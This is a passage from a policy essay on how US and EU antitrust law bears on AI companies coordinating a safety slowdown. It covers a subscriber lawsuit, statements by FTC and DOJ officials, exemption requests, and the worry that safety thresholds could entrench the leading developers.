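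Customers have already sued over the calls for a slowdown. On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his essay, subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (which the suit calls SpaceXAI). They allege that the companies agreed to slow development and so made subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs also cite the employees' letter from July, but they do not object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

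The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. Executives publicly supported one another's views, but none named a model to delay or a date they would all wait until. Their statements seem to be weak evidence of an agreement. The suit could still make lawyers more cautious about the detailed conversations that a real common limit would require, since successful plaintiffs in antitrust cases can recover three times their losses.

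Enforcement can create a further antitrust problem. Suppose members agreed that cloud-computing companies in the group would not serve a developer that broke the threshold or left. The threat might work, but a court could treat the agreement as a group boycott. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers that fined its members and boycotted shops selling copied designs, although the guild said it was preventing theft. FINRA has more freedom to punish its members because Congress authorised this form of self-regulation and the SEC supervises it.

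American permission would also not be enough for companies that operate in Europe, because the EU's competition rules expressly mention agreements that limit or control "technical development". According to Fladgate, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in September that she would invite frontier developers to discuss how the EU could support pacing. However, that invitation would not exempt any agreement between the companies from those rules.

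### Whether developers need a waiver

In September, Amodei asked the US government to mediate safety discussions between developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin. They may have been referring to different activities, since companies can develop tests and exchange safety research under existing law, but agreeing to limit the pace of development carries much more antitrust risk.

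Some companies have apparently asked for more than Amodei described. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request a ruse.

Antitrust officials from both parties have been sceptical of exemptions for AI companies. According to Fladgate, Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he told an audience in Washington, meaning that the leaders could use both to keep competitors out. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argued that existing law already covers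 dangerous products and that "there's no AI exemption". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law leaves room for safety work and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Mondaq quotes all four officials.

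Woodward alluded to a 2014 Justice Department and FTC policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information. The agencies said that companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by exchanging technical details of threats, such as the signature of an attack or a way to block it. The statement did not cover exchanges about prices, output, customers or strategic plans. By analogy, a developer could tell rivals how criminals had got around its biological filter, but telling them when it planned to release its next model would carry more antitrust risk.

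The same reasoning probably covers much of the Frontier Model Forum's information sharing. It may also help OpenAI and Anthropic. Fladgate reports that the two companies were negotiating an agreement to test each other's commercially available models for vulnerabilities, with each promising not to keep the other's data. If each company then decides for itself how to respond to the results, the agreement looks much more like joint testing than a joint slowdown.

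Companies have had less general guidance since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on a replacement. Woodward said in September that the department was considering guidance on AI safety, but it appears not to have issued any by mid-November. At that time, most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. The department's position could change under new leadership. President Trump nominated Adam Candeub in July to head the department's antitrust division, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

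In the meantime, a group can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan. One of the Chamber's experts wanted prompt answers to these requests. A letter or new guidelines would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but would not stop customers or state governments from suing. Only Congress can create a new exemption from the antitrust laws.

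If a standards body notifies the government of its work, a federal statute can protect it from triple damages and ensure that courts apply the rule of reason. But the statute does not protect the companies that take part in the body, and it requires an open and balanced process. The planned Standards Authority might not qualify if its three founders kept control of the rules.

Altman is therefore probably right that developers can start on common tests without a waiver, and Amodei is right that some forms of pacing need government help. If companies want a common limit on capability, the safest legal route is to ask the government to impose one. American antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition, and a company that slows down because the law requires it has not made a private agreement to do so.

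### Rules written by the leading developers

Ferguson's concern about moats applies even to shared thresholds that are legal. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model meets it. It might, for instance, favour safeguards it has already built. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to makers of new drugs designing an approval process that makers of generics can't afford. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would stop new companies from growing and that open models may be the biggest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI.

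Companies have misused safety standards in this way before. In 1980 a private association that writes the US model code for electrical wiring considered approving plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires. The association had fair procedures on paper, but they did not prevent makers of steel conduit from packing the meeting with 230 people recruited to join and vote against the proposal. It failed by four votes. A manufacturer of plastic conduit sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to exempt the leading steel conduit producer from antitrust liability.

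Supporters of thresholds can reply that a rule based on capability spares companies whose models are below it. Amodei's June proposal for compulsory testing would similarly exempt models trained with less than a set amount of computing power, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026). If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.04% of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion but 20% at one that earns $100 million. An exemption would save the smaller company most of that cost until it built a model capable enough to be dangerous.

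The exemption would become less useful as smaller developers caught up. This year's frontier model may be ordinary in two years, but it would still exceed a fixed threshold for helping novices make pathogens. By then the leaders might have spread the cost of their safeguards over millions of customers. A group could reduce smaller companies' disadvantage by sharing its tests and safety tools cheaply, and by giving those companies and independent experts enough votes to stop the founders from writing the rules for themselves.

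Developers of open models have a harder problem because they cannot monitor everyone who downloads the weights, ban a dangerous user or withdraw the model later. If a shared minimum standard required those safeguards, no open model above the threshold could comply, however small its developer. That might be justified for a weakest-link risk, such as a model that could help start a pandemic. But if the standard instead specified how hard it must be to obtain dangerous help, open developers could at least try other methods, such as leaving dangerous biology out of the training data. They would then have to show that users could not easily restore that knowledge.
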